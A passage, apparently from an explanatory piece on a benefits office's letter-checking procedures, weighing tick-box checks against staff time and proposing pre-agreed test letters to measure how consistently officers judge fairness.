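| Make sure that appeal rights are included | Highlight the paragraph about them | The paragraph is out of date |
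| Raise any concerns | Press "hold", which sends the letter to a named colleague | The colleague always releases it |

These acts are easier to sample than a signature, and some make officers more likely to do the check. But if the first three each add 20 seconds per letter, the office would need another 167 hours a month, a quarter more than it has now. Without extra staff, officers would have three minutes per letter for everything else, and might catch more wrong amounts but fewer of the errors that no box covers.

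Some instructions can't be turned into a tick-box check. "Decide whether the letter treats the claimant fairly" requires judgement, and a ticked box marked "fair" would show only that the officer had ticked it. To test that judgement, the office needs prepared letters on which experienced staff have already agreed an answer, so that it can measure how often officers reach the same one.
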